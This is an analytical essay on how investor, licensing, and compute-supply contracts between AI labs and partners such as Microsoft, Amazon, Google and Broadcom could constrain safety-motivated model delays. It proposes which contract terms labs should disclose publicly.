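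### Exclusivity and equal treatment

FTC staff also found terms that affected when labs could release models. At least one lab effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud equal to those on its own developer service, and it could not launch a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud. In an internal document, a cloud company called it a "core ask" to get models and updates at the same time as the lab's own service.

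An equal-treatment clause makes a cautious release harder. A lab might want to offer a model to a few thousand of its own customers for two weeks and watch for misuse before letting its cloud partners sell it. The clause could prevent this unless it exempts trials. The lab can still withhold the model from everyone without breaching the clause. After a release, the clause could help if it means that the partners' customers get safety fixes as soon as the lab's own customers do.

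Exclusivity can strengthen a partner's position in a dispute. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the companies reaffirmed the arrangement in 2023. If they had disagreed about a model during that period, OpenAI could not simply have moved its work to another cloud company.

### Board observers

A board observer sees more of a lab's decision-making than an investor who receives occasional notices. Observers can hear directors debate a delayed model and often join the discussion, but they generally don't owe the company a director's duties. Many agreements let the board exclude them when it discusses legal advice or a conflict of interest.

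Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, when it gave up the seat as competition authorities examined the partnership. According to the FTC's report, Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, and a company spokesperson promised "regular stakeholder meetings". If the law had required OpenAI to disclose only its board observers, the public would have learned that Microsoft had given up its seat, but not that it would still get information in other meetings.

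An investor and a lab can also share a director. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for over three years. Unlike an observer, he could vote on both boards and owed duties to both companies. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest.

### Material influence in UK merger law

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review some deals in which one company gains "material influence" over another's policy, even if it doesn't gain control. A stake of more than 25% is normally enough. The CMA can also find material influence at 15%, or occasionally less, if the investor has other sources of influence, such as board seats or financial and supply agreements.

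The CMA reached a different result for each of the three partnerships that the FTC studied:

- In September 2024, it decided that it could not investigate Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK sales and the two companies' combined market share were too small.
- In November 2024, it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.
- In March 2025, it concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gone on to gain control. There was therefore no new merger for it to review.

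The Microsoft decision is the strongest official evidence that partners can have influence without votes. Microsoft could not elect OpenAI's directors, yet a regulator found that it could materially influence the lab's commercial policy. The finding does not establish that Microsoft could influence safety decisions, since a partner might affect a lab's prices and customers but not its testing. The decisions about Anthropic came before Google promised to invest up to $40 billion more in 2026, so they are weak evidence about Google's influence today.

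### Influence without a contract at OpenAI

Microsoft had no seat or observer on OpenAI's board when the board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. According to press accounts, it learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did. No known contract term gave Microsoft a veto or a right to be consulted.

Three days later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. OpenAI's staff threatened to follow them, and the agreement on Altman's return came late the next day. Microsoft got its observer seat, a formal right, only after it had already used its influence.

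If OpenAI had published all its contracts on November 16, readers would have seen that it relied on Microsoft's cloud and that Microsoft had a licence to its technology, which later made Microsoft's job offers more credible. But Microsoft hadn't made those offers yet, and readers couldn't have learned from any contract how many employees would support Altman.

A lab could try to prevent a repeat by getting its investors to promise not to hire its staff, but such promises can break competition law and would leave researchers with fewer places to go if they wanted to resign over safety. Outsiders would learn more about such pressure from a record of what a partner said and offered during a dispute.

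### Which vetoes and consultation rights should be public

A veto passes the public-safety test if it covers releasing, restricting or withdrawing a model, or changing its safeguards. A veto over replacing the chief executive also passes if the lab relies on its board to stop a dangerous release.

Whether a lab should disclose an investor's veto over money depends on how long the lab's cash would last. A lab with $6 billion that loses $1 billion a month has just enough to get through a six-month delay without borrowing, so it could keep an investor's veto over loans private. If it loses $2 billion a month, it would run out after three months and should publish the veto.

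For each veto that passes, a lab should publish the covered actions, the holder's name and the amount that triggers the right. It should also say how long the holder has to answer, who can overrule a refusal, what happens if the lab acts without consent, and when the veto ends.

Labs, especially those short of cash, could fairly object that publishing their exact borrowing limit would help lenders bargain for better terms. They could instead disclose how many months of spending they can borrow without consent, which is closer to what the public needs to know. Vetoes over dividends or small property deals would usually fail the test for disclosure, and leaving them out would make the important ones easier to find.

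Most consultation rights would also fail the test. For example, a promise to discuss marketing plans with a partner has little effect on whether a lab can hold back a model. A consultation right passes if the lab must give notice before an urgent withdrawal, or if a company with a competing model would hear about safety delays before the public. The lab should then publish who receives the notice, how far in advance, and any exception for emergencies.

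The same rule should cover regular private meetings about model releases, whatever the companies call them. A lab should also name each board observer and the investor they represent, and state whether the observer must leave the room when directors discuss delaying a model.

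## Rights to use, release and see models

Unlike a veto, which lets an investor stop a lab from acting, a licence may let a partner act without the lab. Suppose a lab's directors vote six to one to hold back a finished model for six months. The investor who chose the losing director has to accept the result, but a cloud company that already has the weights and a licence to sell the model could put it on sale the next morning. If the licence forbids this, the lab can sue, but customers might use the model for weeks before a judge rules.

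Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that the company's agreement with OpenAI gave it rights to intellectual property but not control over the lab, according to Redmondmag's *Nadella testimony sharpens focus on Microsoft role* (2026). Company lawyers have good reasons to distinguish such rights from control, but a partner that can run and sell a model may have little need to control the lab that made it.

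### Five rights over a model

A licence to the weights lets a partner run a model on its own computers. How much this threatens a safety delay depends on whether the partner receives the weights when training ends or only on release day, whether the licence covers every model the lab trains or only those it sells, and whether the lab can suspend the licence for safety reasons.

Access to research methods takes longer to use but is harder to take back. A partner that knows how a lab trained a model can build a similar one, even if the lab never releases its own. Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and in future it may place one for every ten OpenAI employees, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). At a lab with 5,000 staff, that would be 500 people, some of whom would probably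 hear about a delay and the reasons for it before the lab's board did.

A right of first or exclusive distribution determines where customers can buy a model, but it doesn't let the partner release one on its own. A partner that sells a model first normally needs it before launch day to install and test it, so the partner tends to get early access too.

Early access lets a partner try out an unreleased model or build products with it. The partner's engineers may find faults that the lab missed. The risk is that the partner tests the model on members of the public.

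A partner with a say in release review helps decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The partner could use this role to push for faster releases, but the review can also restrain the partner. If a joint committee must approve every deployment, the partner cannot deploy models as freely as its licence would otherwise allow.

Much of the public evidence about Microsoft's rights comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the lab, its leaders and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission to enrich insiders and Microsoft. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the court dismissed his claims on May 18, 2026 because he had sued too late. The court therefore never decided whether Microsoft's rights had harmed the mission. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from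 the case, cautions that Musk's side selected the exhibits to support his claims. This is a reason to be careful with the emails and recollections, but it matters less for the contract terms, several of which Microsoft's own witnesses confirmed.

### The clause that could end Microsoft's licence

In July 2019, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The word "pre-AGI" implied that Microsoft would have no rights to such systems. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the lab had built one.

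This gave the board an unusual safety power, because it could put the most capable future models out of reach of OpenAI's largest investor by declaring AGI. But the power did not cover dangerous models that fell short of AGI. If OpenAI had built a model that gave expert help with biological weapons but could not do most jobs, the board could not have used the clause to keep it from Microsoft.

The 2019 deal also gave Microsoft a veto that the companies' announcement did not mention. An internal OpenAI memo from June of that year, which GeekWire found among the exhibits, describes approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed a majority of the limited partners, weighted by investment, and Microsoft had supplied 85% of the money. The examples did not include dismissing the chief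 executive, which fits with the board dismissing Sam Altman in 2023 without consulting Microsoft.

By 2023 the AGI clause included a financial definition of AGI. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported, from documents OpenAI had given to investors, that the lab would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this was in addition to the requirement to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

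The new definition tied the board's power to investors' returns, which have little to do with how dangerous a model is. OpenAI could have built a system that outperformed most workers and still have had to license it to Microsoft because it could not yet earn enough. Still, there were reasons to use a dollar figure. "Most economically valuable work" is vague, a court can apply a number more easily, and Microsoft would not want to lose its licence whenever the board chose to call a model AGI.

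The threshold may also have been rising. According to GeekWire's report on Nadella's testimony, a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment, increasing 20% a year from 2025, a rate that would roughly double it in four years. If the AGI definition followed what investors were owed, OpenAI would have needed more profit each year to meet it, however capable its models were.

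### How Microsoft gained rights to models after AGI

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI finishing the change by the end of the year. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, but that its approval rights over major decisions covered the change, so OpenAI could not go ahead without Microsoft's approval.

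On September 11, Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI announced a non-binding memorandum on the next phase of their partnership without disclosing its terms. The final agreement followed on October 28, when OpenAI (2025) published a summary. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would now have to verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft's rights to research would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

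Microsoft thus had a veto over OpenAI's structure, and in the negotiations it obtained a licence to the models that the 2019 deal had withheld. In the concessions to OpenAI, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply the lab's computing, and OpenAI became free to release some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The earlier contract had evidently restricted such releases, so a partner's commercial rights can prevent a model's release as well as lead to it.

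The companies' summary did not name the panel's members or explain how they would recognize AGI. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, a news report, noted the missing details and described the $100 billion threshold as an earlier arrangement. On February 27, 2026, the day OpenAI announced a deal with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same" (OpenAI, 2026). Neither this statement nor the October summary gave the definition.

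The clause was gone two months later, when OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement on April 27 without mentioning AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from revenue would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence would run through 2032. Willison took this phrase about progress to mean that the AGI clause was dead. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) reported that the expert panel had gone too, and that OpenAI might never have to announce that it had reached AGI.

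The table compares when each term took effect with when the public could read about it.

| Term | In effect | Public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's approval rights over major decisions | Mid-2019 | Court exhibits, early 2026 | About six and a half years |
| Microsoft's second investment, up to $2 billion | March 2021 | Microsoft, January 2023 | 22 months |
| The $100 billion definition of AGI | 2023 | News report, December 2024 | One to two years |
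| Right to place staff inside OpenAI | January 2023 or earlier | Trial testimony, May 2026 | At least three years |
| Expert panel and licence to models after AGI | October 28, 2025 | The companies, same day | None |
| End of the AGI clause | April 27, 2026 | Inferred from OpenAI's announcement, same day | None |
| $38 billion cap on payments to Microsoft | April 27, 2026 | News report, May 2026 | Two weeks |

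The companies now publish the outline of their deals much sooner, but the definitions and amounts still came from reporters. The older terms became public only because a co-founder sued.

### What Microsoft can do through 2032

Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032. According to OpenAI's October 2025 summary, the rights Microsoft retained included those to model weights, model architecture, and the code for running models and fine-tuning them (training them further for particular tasks). The licence excludes OpenAI's consumer hardware. OpenAI must also release its products first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to.

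Microsoft's licence has been non-exclusive since April, so OpenAI may license the same technology to others. This makes Microsoft's position less valuable commercially but doesn't reduce what Microsoft can do with a model. If OpenAI grants more such licences, it will have to persuade more companies when it wants to withdraw a model.

The April amendment's effect on research rights is less clear, and OpenAI's announcement did not mention them. If the October terms survive without the expert panel, they presumably run through 2030. In October, OpenAI defined research as its confidential methods for developing models, and included "models intended for internal deployment or research only". Lockwood, in notes on the agreement, found the boundary between research and other rights unclear.

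The boundary between research models and products could decide who controls a dangerous model. Suppose OpenAI trains a model to sell, its Safety and Security Committee halts the release, and OpenAI keeps the model for its own researchers. If the contract treats the model as a product not yet launched, Microsoft's rights last through 2032. If the contract treats it as a research model, those rights may end two years earlier, and Microsoft may be able to study the model but not sell it. The contract may well specify which category applies, but OpenAI's summary of it doesn't.

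In October, OpenAI used the phrase "appropriate safety guardrails" without defining it or naming who would judge what was appropriate. This leaves the most important question unanswered, which is whether a halt at OpenAI also binds Microsoft. The phrase could mean that Microsoft must follow the committee's decisions, or equally that Microsoft adds its own filters and releases the model when it likes. In the October summary, it also appears to cover only models developed after AGI, and OpenAI did not repeat it in April.

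Microsoft has a legitimate commercial reason to want a licence that survives trouble at the lab, because businesses that build on a model need to know they can rely on it. During the crisis over Altman's dismissal in 2023, Nadella told a magazine, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability", and said that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". When lawyers questioned him about this at the trial, he said he had wanted customers to know they could count on Microsoft, according to The American Bazaar. But the rights that would keep Microsoft's products running if OpenAI collapsed could also let Microsoft keep running a model that OpenAI had decided to switch off.

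### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft has deployed an OpenAI model before a safety review at least once. In 2022 it tested a version of GPT-4 on users in India through its search engine, Bing. The two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, set up to review models before release, had not yet evaluated that version.

Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, described the test to the jury in May 2026. She said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but she was concerned about the process because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her low estimate of the danger is more convincing because Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness.

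The New Yorker had published a more critical account in April. According to the summary in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance. Microsoft at first denied to The New York Times that the Indian tests had involved GPT-4, but later confirmed that they had. The users did not know which model they were talking to.

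OpenAI's directors learned of the India test by accident, when one of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. According to a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, summarized in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors that winter that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, another director, later found that it had approved only one. TechCrunch reports that the India test was among the warning signs that led the board to dismiss Altman a year later.

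These accounts do not show whether Microsoft broke its contract. If the licence required the safety board's approval, the rule was sound but Microsoft ignored it, so publishing the rule would not have warned anyone. If the licence did not require approval, the board could only advise a partner that already had the model. An outsider who knew about the board but not the licence might have trusted the board too much.

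The trial also covered alleged lapses that did not involve Microsoft. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about the release of GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, according to Piedmont Exedra. If these accounts are right, OpenAI's chief executive bypassed the review, and no disclosure about partners would have revealed it.

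### Influence over release dates

Partners can also affect when a product comes out without having a contractual right to do so. In January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman asked whether he had "any preference on when we do it". Nadella answered that sooner was best, and the paid version went on sale on February 1. The exchange concerned billing for a chatbot already in use, and Altman also had reason to hurry because OpenAI was short of computing capacity. It shows that Altman readily consulted his largest investor on timing, but not that Nadella changed the date.

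Piedmont Exedra reports that Microsoft had a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of OpenAI's technology. The major decisions GeekWire lists from the 2019 memo concerned company structure and payments. The two descriptions may refer to different clauses, or the right may have widened over three rounds of investment. Withdrawing a model that Microsoft sells would affect its commercial use. If the right covered such a decision and still exists, OpenAI must at least hear from Microsoft before acting.

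### Amazon's and Google's rights

Until April 2026, Microsoft was the only cloud company that could offer developers direct access to OpenAI's models. In the February joint statement, OpenAI and Microsoft said that even requests arising from OpenAI's work with Amazon would run on Azure if they were "stateless", meaning handled without any memory of earlier requests. The April amendment ended that exclusivity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced that OpenAI's models would be available on Amazon's Bedrock service within weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026).

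OpenAI's April announcement doesn't specify whether Amazon runs its own copies of the weights or must remove a model that OpenAI withdraws. Amazon would have some leverage in a dispute about this because its promised $35 billion investment depends on the two companies continuing to collaborate.

Rijo's inventory of Anthropic's exhibits lists no contract for cloud companies to sell Claude, so readers of those exhibits can't compare Amazon's or Google's rights over Claude with Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's models. FTC staff found that at least one lab could not launch a model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, but they did not name the lab.

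Anthropic's September 2026 charter requires the company to notify its trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. This is a partial safeguard, and it suggests that Anthropic regards handing over weights as a safety decision. The trustees could ask what a cloud company may do with the weights, but the public would not learn the answer.

### Which licence terms should be public

A licence to the weights of a lab's most capable models almost always passes the public-safety test. If the licence lets another company sell a model that the lab has halted, the model could still reach the market, which an outsider who knows only the lab's safety policy would not expect.

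The other rights pass the test less often. Access to research methods passes if it covers models that the lab has decided not to release, or lets the partner build equivalent ones. Early access passes if the partner may test the model with the public, but not if its engineers may only test it in-house. The rule that OpenAI's products appear first on Azure would probably fail, because OpenAI can still hold a product back from all platforms, including Azure. The rule would pass if it set a deadline for delivery or prevented OpenAI from running a small trial elsewhere. A partner's seat on a release committee passes, and the lab should also publish whether the committee's decisions bind the partner.

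One reason to ask for the whole licence is that an accurate summary can still mislead, as the AGI clause showed. Readers of the 2019 announcement knew that Microsoft's rights stopped at AGI, and would reasonably have assumed that AGI meant what it did in OpenAI's charter. By 2023 the term also meant roughly $100 billion in profits, so a summary without the definition left out most of what the clause did.

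But a full licence also contains prices, technical specifications and perhaps the locations where a partner stores the weights. Publishing those locations would help thieves and hostile governments and make the models less safe. Most readers would also struggle to find the few important clauses in a contract of several hundred pages.

A better rule would require the exact wording of a short list of clauses, along with every definition they rely on. The clauses would be those that establish:

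- who may deploy the model, and whether this includes models the lab has not released
- when the partner receives the weights
- whose safeguards apply, and who decides whether they are adequate
- whether the lab can suspend or withdraw the model, and how quickly the partner must comply
- when the licence ends

Under this rule, OpenAI would have to publish what "appropriate safety guardrails" means if the phrase is still in its contract. It could keep its prices and the location of its weights secret.

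Labs might object that publishing withdrawal terms would frighten customers. A bank that runs its fraud checks on a model may choose a rival whose contracts are secret if it reads that the lab can switch the model off with a day's notice. The objection is weaker if every lab has to publish the same clauses. A lab can also reassure the bank by promising to keep an older, safer model available as a replacement.

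Labs should announce plainly when they change or remove any of these clauses. In April 2026, readers had to infer from a phrase about revenue payments that the AGI clause had ended.

Even the complete licence would not have revealed the test in India, because a contract sets out only what a partner may do. A lab should therefore also report each case in which a partner deploys a model without a required safety review. With a 30-day deadline, the lab would have time to establish the facts, and the public would have learned about the India test in 2022 or early 2023.

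## Compute supply and funding conditions

A lab that faces no vetoes and shares its weights with nobody must still pay for compute while a model is delayed. It may also depend on money an investor has promised to provide only after sales reach a certain level.

### Bills that continue during a delay

Many supply contracts require the lab to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, an arrangement known as take-or-pay. If the minimum is $2 billion a month, a lab that holds a model back for six months still owes $12 billion.

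Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's report on the company's filing of November 2, 2026. Other published totals are lower, partly because they come from the October version of the filing. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion with chip leases.

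Anthropic owes only part of this regardless of use. Sean found firm minimum commitments of $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft in the November amendment. A week earlier, the figure for the same three companies was about $269 billion, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and Kahn notes that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, roughly 1% of what it has committed to spend. If a delayed model led customers to switch to a rival, Anthropic's income could fall within weeks while its minimum payments stayed the same.

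However, the payments fall due only as suppliers deliver the capacity, and much of it has not arrived. By June 30, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A six-month delay in early 2027 would therefore probably be easier to afford than the same delay in 2028, unless revenue grows as fast as the bills. Some of the power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases, so a lab that stopped training larger models for safety reasons could still be paying for their electricity in the 2040s.

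### Funding that depends on revenue or capacity

Google can tie $30 billion of its promised investment in Anthropic to revenue targets. Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's filings that Amazon has offered Anthropic a credit facility, a standing promise to lend, which opens in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity. In July, $15.0 billion of the facility remained, according to AllMind. It would expire in May 2029, 30 months after Anthropic's listing. Anthropic has blacked out Google's revenue targets and the amounts of capacity that release Amazon's money.

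These conditions put pressure on different safety decisions. Holding back a finished model lowers revenue, which could prevent Anthropic from receiving Google's money. It shouldn't affect Amazon's money, because Amazon can keep delivering chips for an unreleased model. A pause in training could have the opposite effect. Anthropic's existing models would keep bringing in revenue for a while, but the company might want to postpone its next chip deliveries, in which case the credit tied to them might not become available.

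The consequences of missing a target matter as much as the target. If the investor's money is only delayed, the lab can borrow to cover the gap, but if the commitment lapses, the lab has to find a new investor just after missing a target.

An investor may also be free to pay despite a missed target. This discretion would leave the lab asking for a favor during a safety delay, and the investor could ask for something in return. If Google, which develops Gemini, had this discretion, it could end up discussing Claude's release date with Anthropic, even if no contract gave it a right to be consulted.

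### Paying chip rent with notes

Anthropic's rent for chips will total $125.2 billion over five years, and Broadcom will accept convertible notes for up to $42 billion of it, about a third, according to *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. At the two rates that Rijo found in the exhibits, 9% normally and 13% for notes issued during a "Breach Period", the first year's interest on $10 billion of notes would be:

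$10 billion × (1 + 0.09/4)⁴ − $10 billion ≈ $0.93 billion at 9%

$10 billion × (1 + 0.13/4)⁴ − $10 billion ≈ $1.36 billion at 13%

The difference is about $430 million. The higher rate depends on when Anthropic issues a note, so it apparently doesn't apply to notes the company issued earlier. If the rent were spread evenly, two quarters' rent would be about $12.5 billion. Paying all of that with notes during a six-month Breach Period would add roughly $540 million of interest in the notes' first year, which is small compared with the rent.

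The note agreement, which Anthropic filed as Exhibit 4.4, defines what triggers a Breach Period. The name implies that Anthropic has broken some obligation. The closest public description is a warning in the prospectus, reported by KSL, about "payment or performance defaults" under the lease. Holding back a model is not obviously either kind of default, because Anthropic could keep paying rent while the model stayed unreleased. There is no good reason to assume that a safety pause would raise the rate by itself, but a long pause could raise it indirectly if Anthropic ran short of cash and missed a payment.

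A default could harm Anthropic much more than the extra interest would. Anthropic warned that a default could make a substantial part of the lease payments due immediately and limit the company's use of the notes to pay them. If half of the total rent came due, for example, Anthropic might need about $63 billion in cash at short notice. A Breach Period is presumably milder, since Anthropic can still issue notes during one.

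Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more. That money can't pay for a delay, so a lab's total cash can overstate how long a delay it could afford.

### Changing suppliers

A contract that either side can cancel quickly may help a lab that wants to pause. Anthropic's $1.25 billion-a-month agreement with SpaceX runs through May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic stopped training for safety reasons, it could give notice and owe only about $3.75 billion more. But SpaceX could also give notice during a pause, when Anthropic might have less money to replace the lost capacity.

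That agreement may no longer be typical of Anthropic's dealings with SpaceX. Kahn gives a combined minimum of $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google's parent, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. Subtracting the $269 billion for the other three leaves about $121 billion for SpaceX, far more than $1.25 billion a month would total by May 2029. Anthropic probably signed a larger deal later, and the 90-day exit may not apply to it.

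In May 2026, SEC staff reviewing SpaceX's stock market listing asked whether the company had considered filing the original agreement as a material contract, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A summary of the price and notice period doesn't show whether SpaceX could suspend service before the notice period ends, for instance after a missed payment.

Anthropic buys capacity from several companies, unlike OpenAI when Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider. But funding can tie a lab to a supplier even without an exclusivity clause. Anthropic can use the Broadcom notes only to pay rent to Broadcom, and it can draw on Amazon's credit only as Amazon delivers capacity. If Anthropic moved its work elsewhere, it could lose the financing as well as the chips.

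FTC staff warned in 2025 that partnerships between labs and cloud companies could make it technically and contractually harder for labs to switch providers. For example, software tuned for Google's processors needs more work to run well on Amazon's. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centers. This could make it less dependent on the cloud companies, though it would still have to pay builders and electricity suppliers during a delay.

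### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI has not published a registration statement, so outsiders can't add up its minimum payments. In its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, later told analysts that there was a "contractual commitment" to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI in 2027, out of a planned 10 gigawatts by 2029, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

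Converting gigawatts to dollars requires some guesswork. Campbell and Pau describe a $35 billion chip order for one gigawatt of capacity for Anthropic. At that price, OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts would cost about $45 billion and the full program $350 billion. Tom's Hardware calls the program a "$10 billion custom silicon program", which would be only $1 billion a gigawatt, though that figure may cover just part of the work. With public estimates this far apart, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI could afford a long delay.

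OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the reporter Ed Zitron made public, suggest that a delay would have been hard to afford that year. The company had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, close to half of which it paid to Microsoft. In a cash shortage, OpenAI would have had to negotiate with Microsoft, its largest supplier and also a major investor. The accounts don't show how much of the Microsoft bill was a fixed minimum, and OpenAI has since raised money and added suppliers.

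### A six-month delay in numbers

Take an imaginary lab that earns $20 billion a quarter, somewhat more than the $17 billion that Fortune reported for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. The following figures are invented:

- If the lab releases its new model on time, revenue rises to $24 billion in the next quarter and $28 billion in the one after.
- If it delays the model for six months, revenue grows more slowly, to $21 billion and then $22 billion.
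- Fixed computing payments are $20 billion a quarter, and other costs are $6 billion a quarter.
- An investor will pay the lab $10 billion if revenue reaches $27 billion in the second quarter.

| Over six months, in billions of dollars | Release on time | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 52 | 43 |
| Fixed computing payments | −40 | −40 |
| Other costs | −12 | −12 |
| Funding from the investor | 10 | 0 |
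| Change in cash | 10 | −9 |

The delay leaves the lab with $19 billion less cash than an on-time release would. Only $9 billion of this is lost revenue. The other $10 billion is investor funding, for which the lab would have owed shares or repayment. The missing funding could still be the more urgent problem if the lab needed it to pay its next bills.

If the imaginary lab started with about $248 billion, roughly Anthropic's cash before its listing plus what it raised in November, it would have $239 billion left after the delay, so the contracts would give it little reason to hurry. Even if the fixed payments doubled to $40 billion a quarter, it would use $49 billion in six months and could continue at that rate for about two and a half years.

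A lab that started with $15 billion would have only $6 billion after the same delay, compared with $25 billion if it had released the model on time. It would then be losing $4 billion a quarter and would run out of money about four and a half months later. Its directors might release the model early to avoid a default, even though no supplier had asked them to.

The result depends heavily on the revenue assumptions. Customers might wait for a better model, or they might leave for good, and then the losses would continue long after the six months. The lab would also save some electricity and staff costs that the table treats as fixed. It has already paid for the processors that would have run the new model, so it could use them for more safety testing at little extra cost.

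### Why suppliers might accept a delay

Take-or-pay contracts are common in industries where a supplier must build something expensive for one customer. A company that spends billions of dollars on a data center needs to know someone will pay for it, and lenders want the same assurance. Without minimum payments, labs would probably have less capacity and pay more for it. Anthropic (2026) described its April agreement with Google and Broadcom as part of a "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure" to serve growing demand.

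Large suppliers also have money at risk if a lab releases a dangerous model. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Google held about 1.77 billion Anthropic shares after the listing. They were worth about $147 billion at the offer price. If an accident cut the share price by a fifth, Google would lose about $29 billion, close to two years of revenue from its Anthropic cloud contract. Delaying a release by six months would cost Google much less, since Anthropic would keep making its minimum payments.

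Broadcom has a similar interest in Anthropic's survival. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are providing $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) says that Broadcom is supporting the equipment's resale value up to the amount of the senior loans. If Anthropic collapsed and the used chips sold for too little, Broadcom could owe a large sum.

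These interests make suppliers more patient with a lab that has plenty of cash. They are less reassuring when a lab is close to default, because a supplier that has guaranteed its debts may want revenue quickly. Broadcom can also bring in a financing partner for the notes. That partner might not sell chips or have a long relationship with Anthropic to protect, so it might be less willing to wait. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's roles as supplier and lender create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect its access to computing power.

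### Is a safety delay excused?

For an outsider, whether a lab's contracts allow for a safety delay matters more than the price of its chips. If the lab can suspend its payments and funding deadlines while it fixes a dangerous model, a high price does little to discourage the delay. If it can't, the outsider needs to know how much cash the lab must pay over the next six or twelve months, but not what it pays for each processor.

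Many commercial contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing. A voluntary safety delay would probably not qualify, because the lab chose it and could still pay. A government order to withdraw a model is more likely to qualify, though these clauses often don't excuse payments. A lab could therefore find it cheaper to wait for an order than to act on its own tests, so readers need to know whether a contract treats voluntary delays and government orders differently.

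Under the public-safety test, a lab should publish any term that treats a safety delay as a default, cancels promised funding or lets a supplier cut off computing capacity. It should also publish the definition of a Breach Period and state how long it has to correct a breach, who can waive a missed target, and whether the money is lost or only postponed. Even a lab with large reserves should publish these terms if the sum involved could decide whether it survives. The test would usually not require a lab to publish the price of a chip or a fixed payment that it could comfortably make throughout a long delay.

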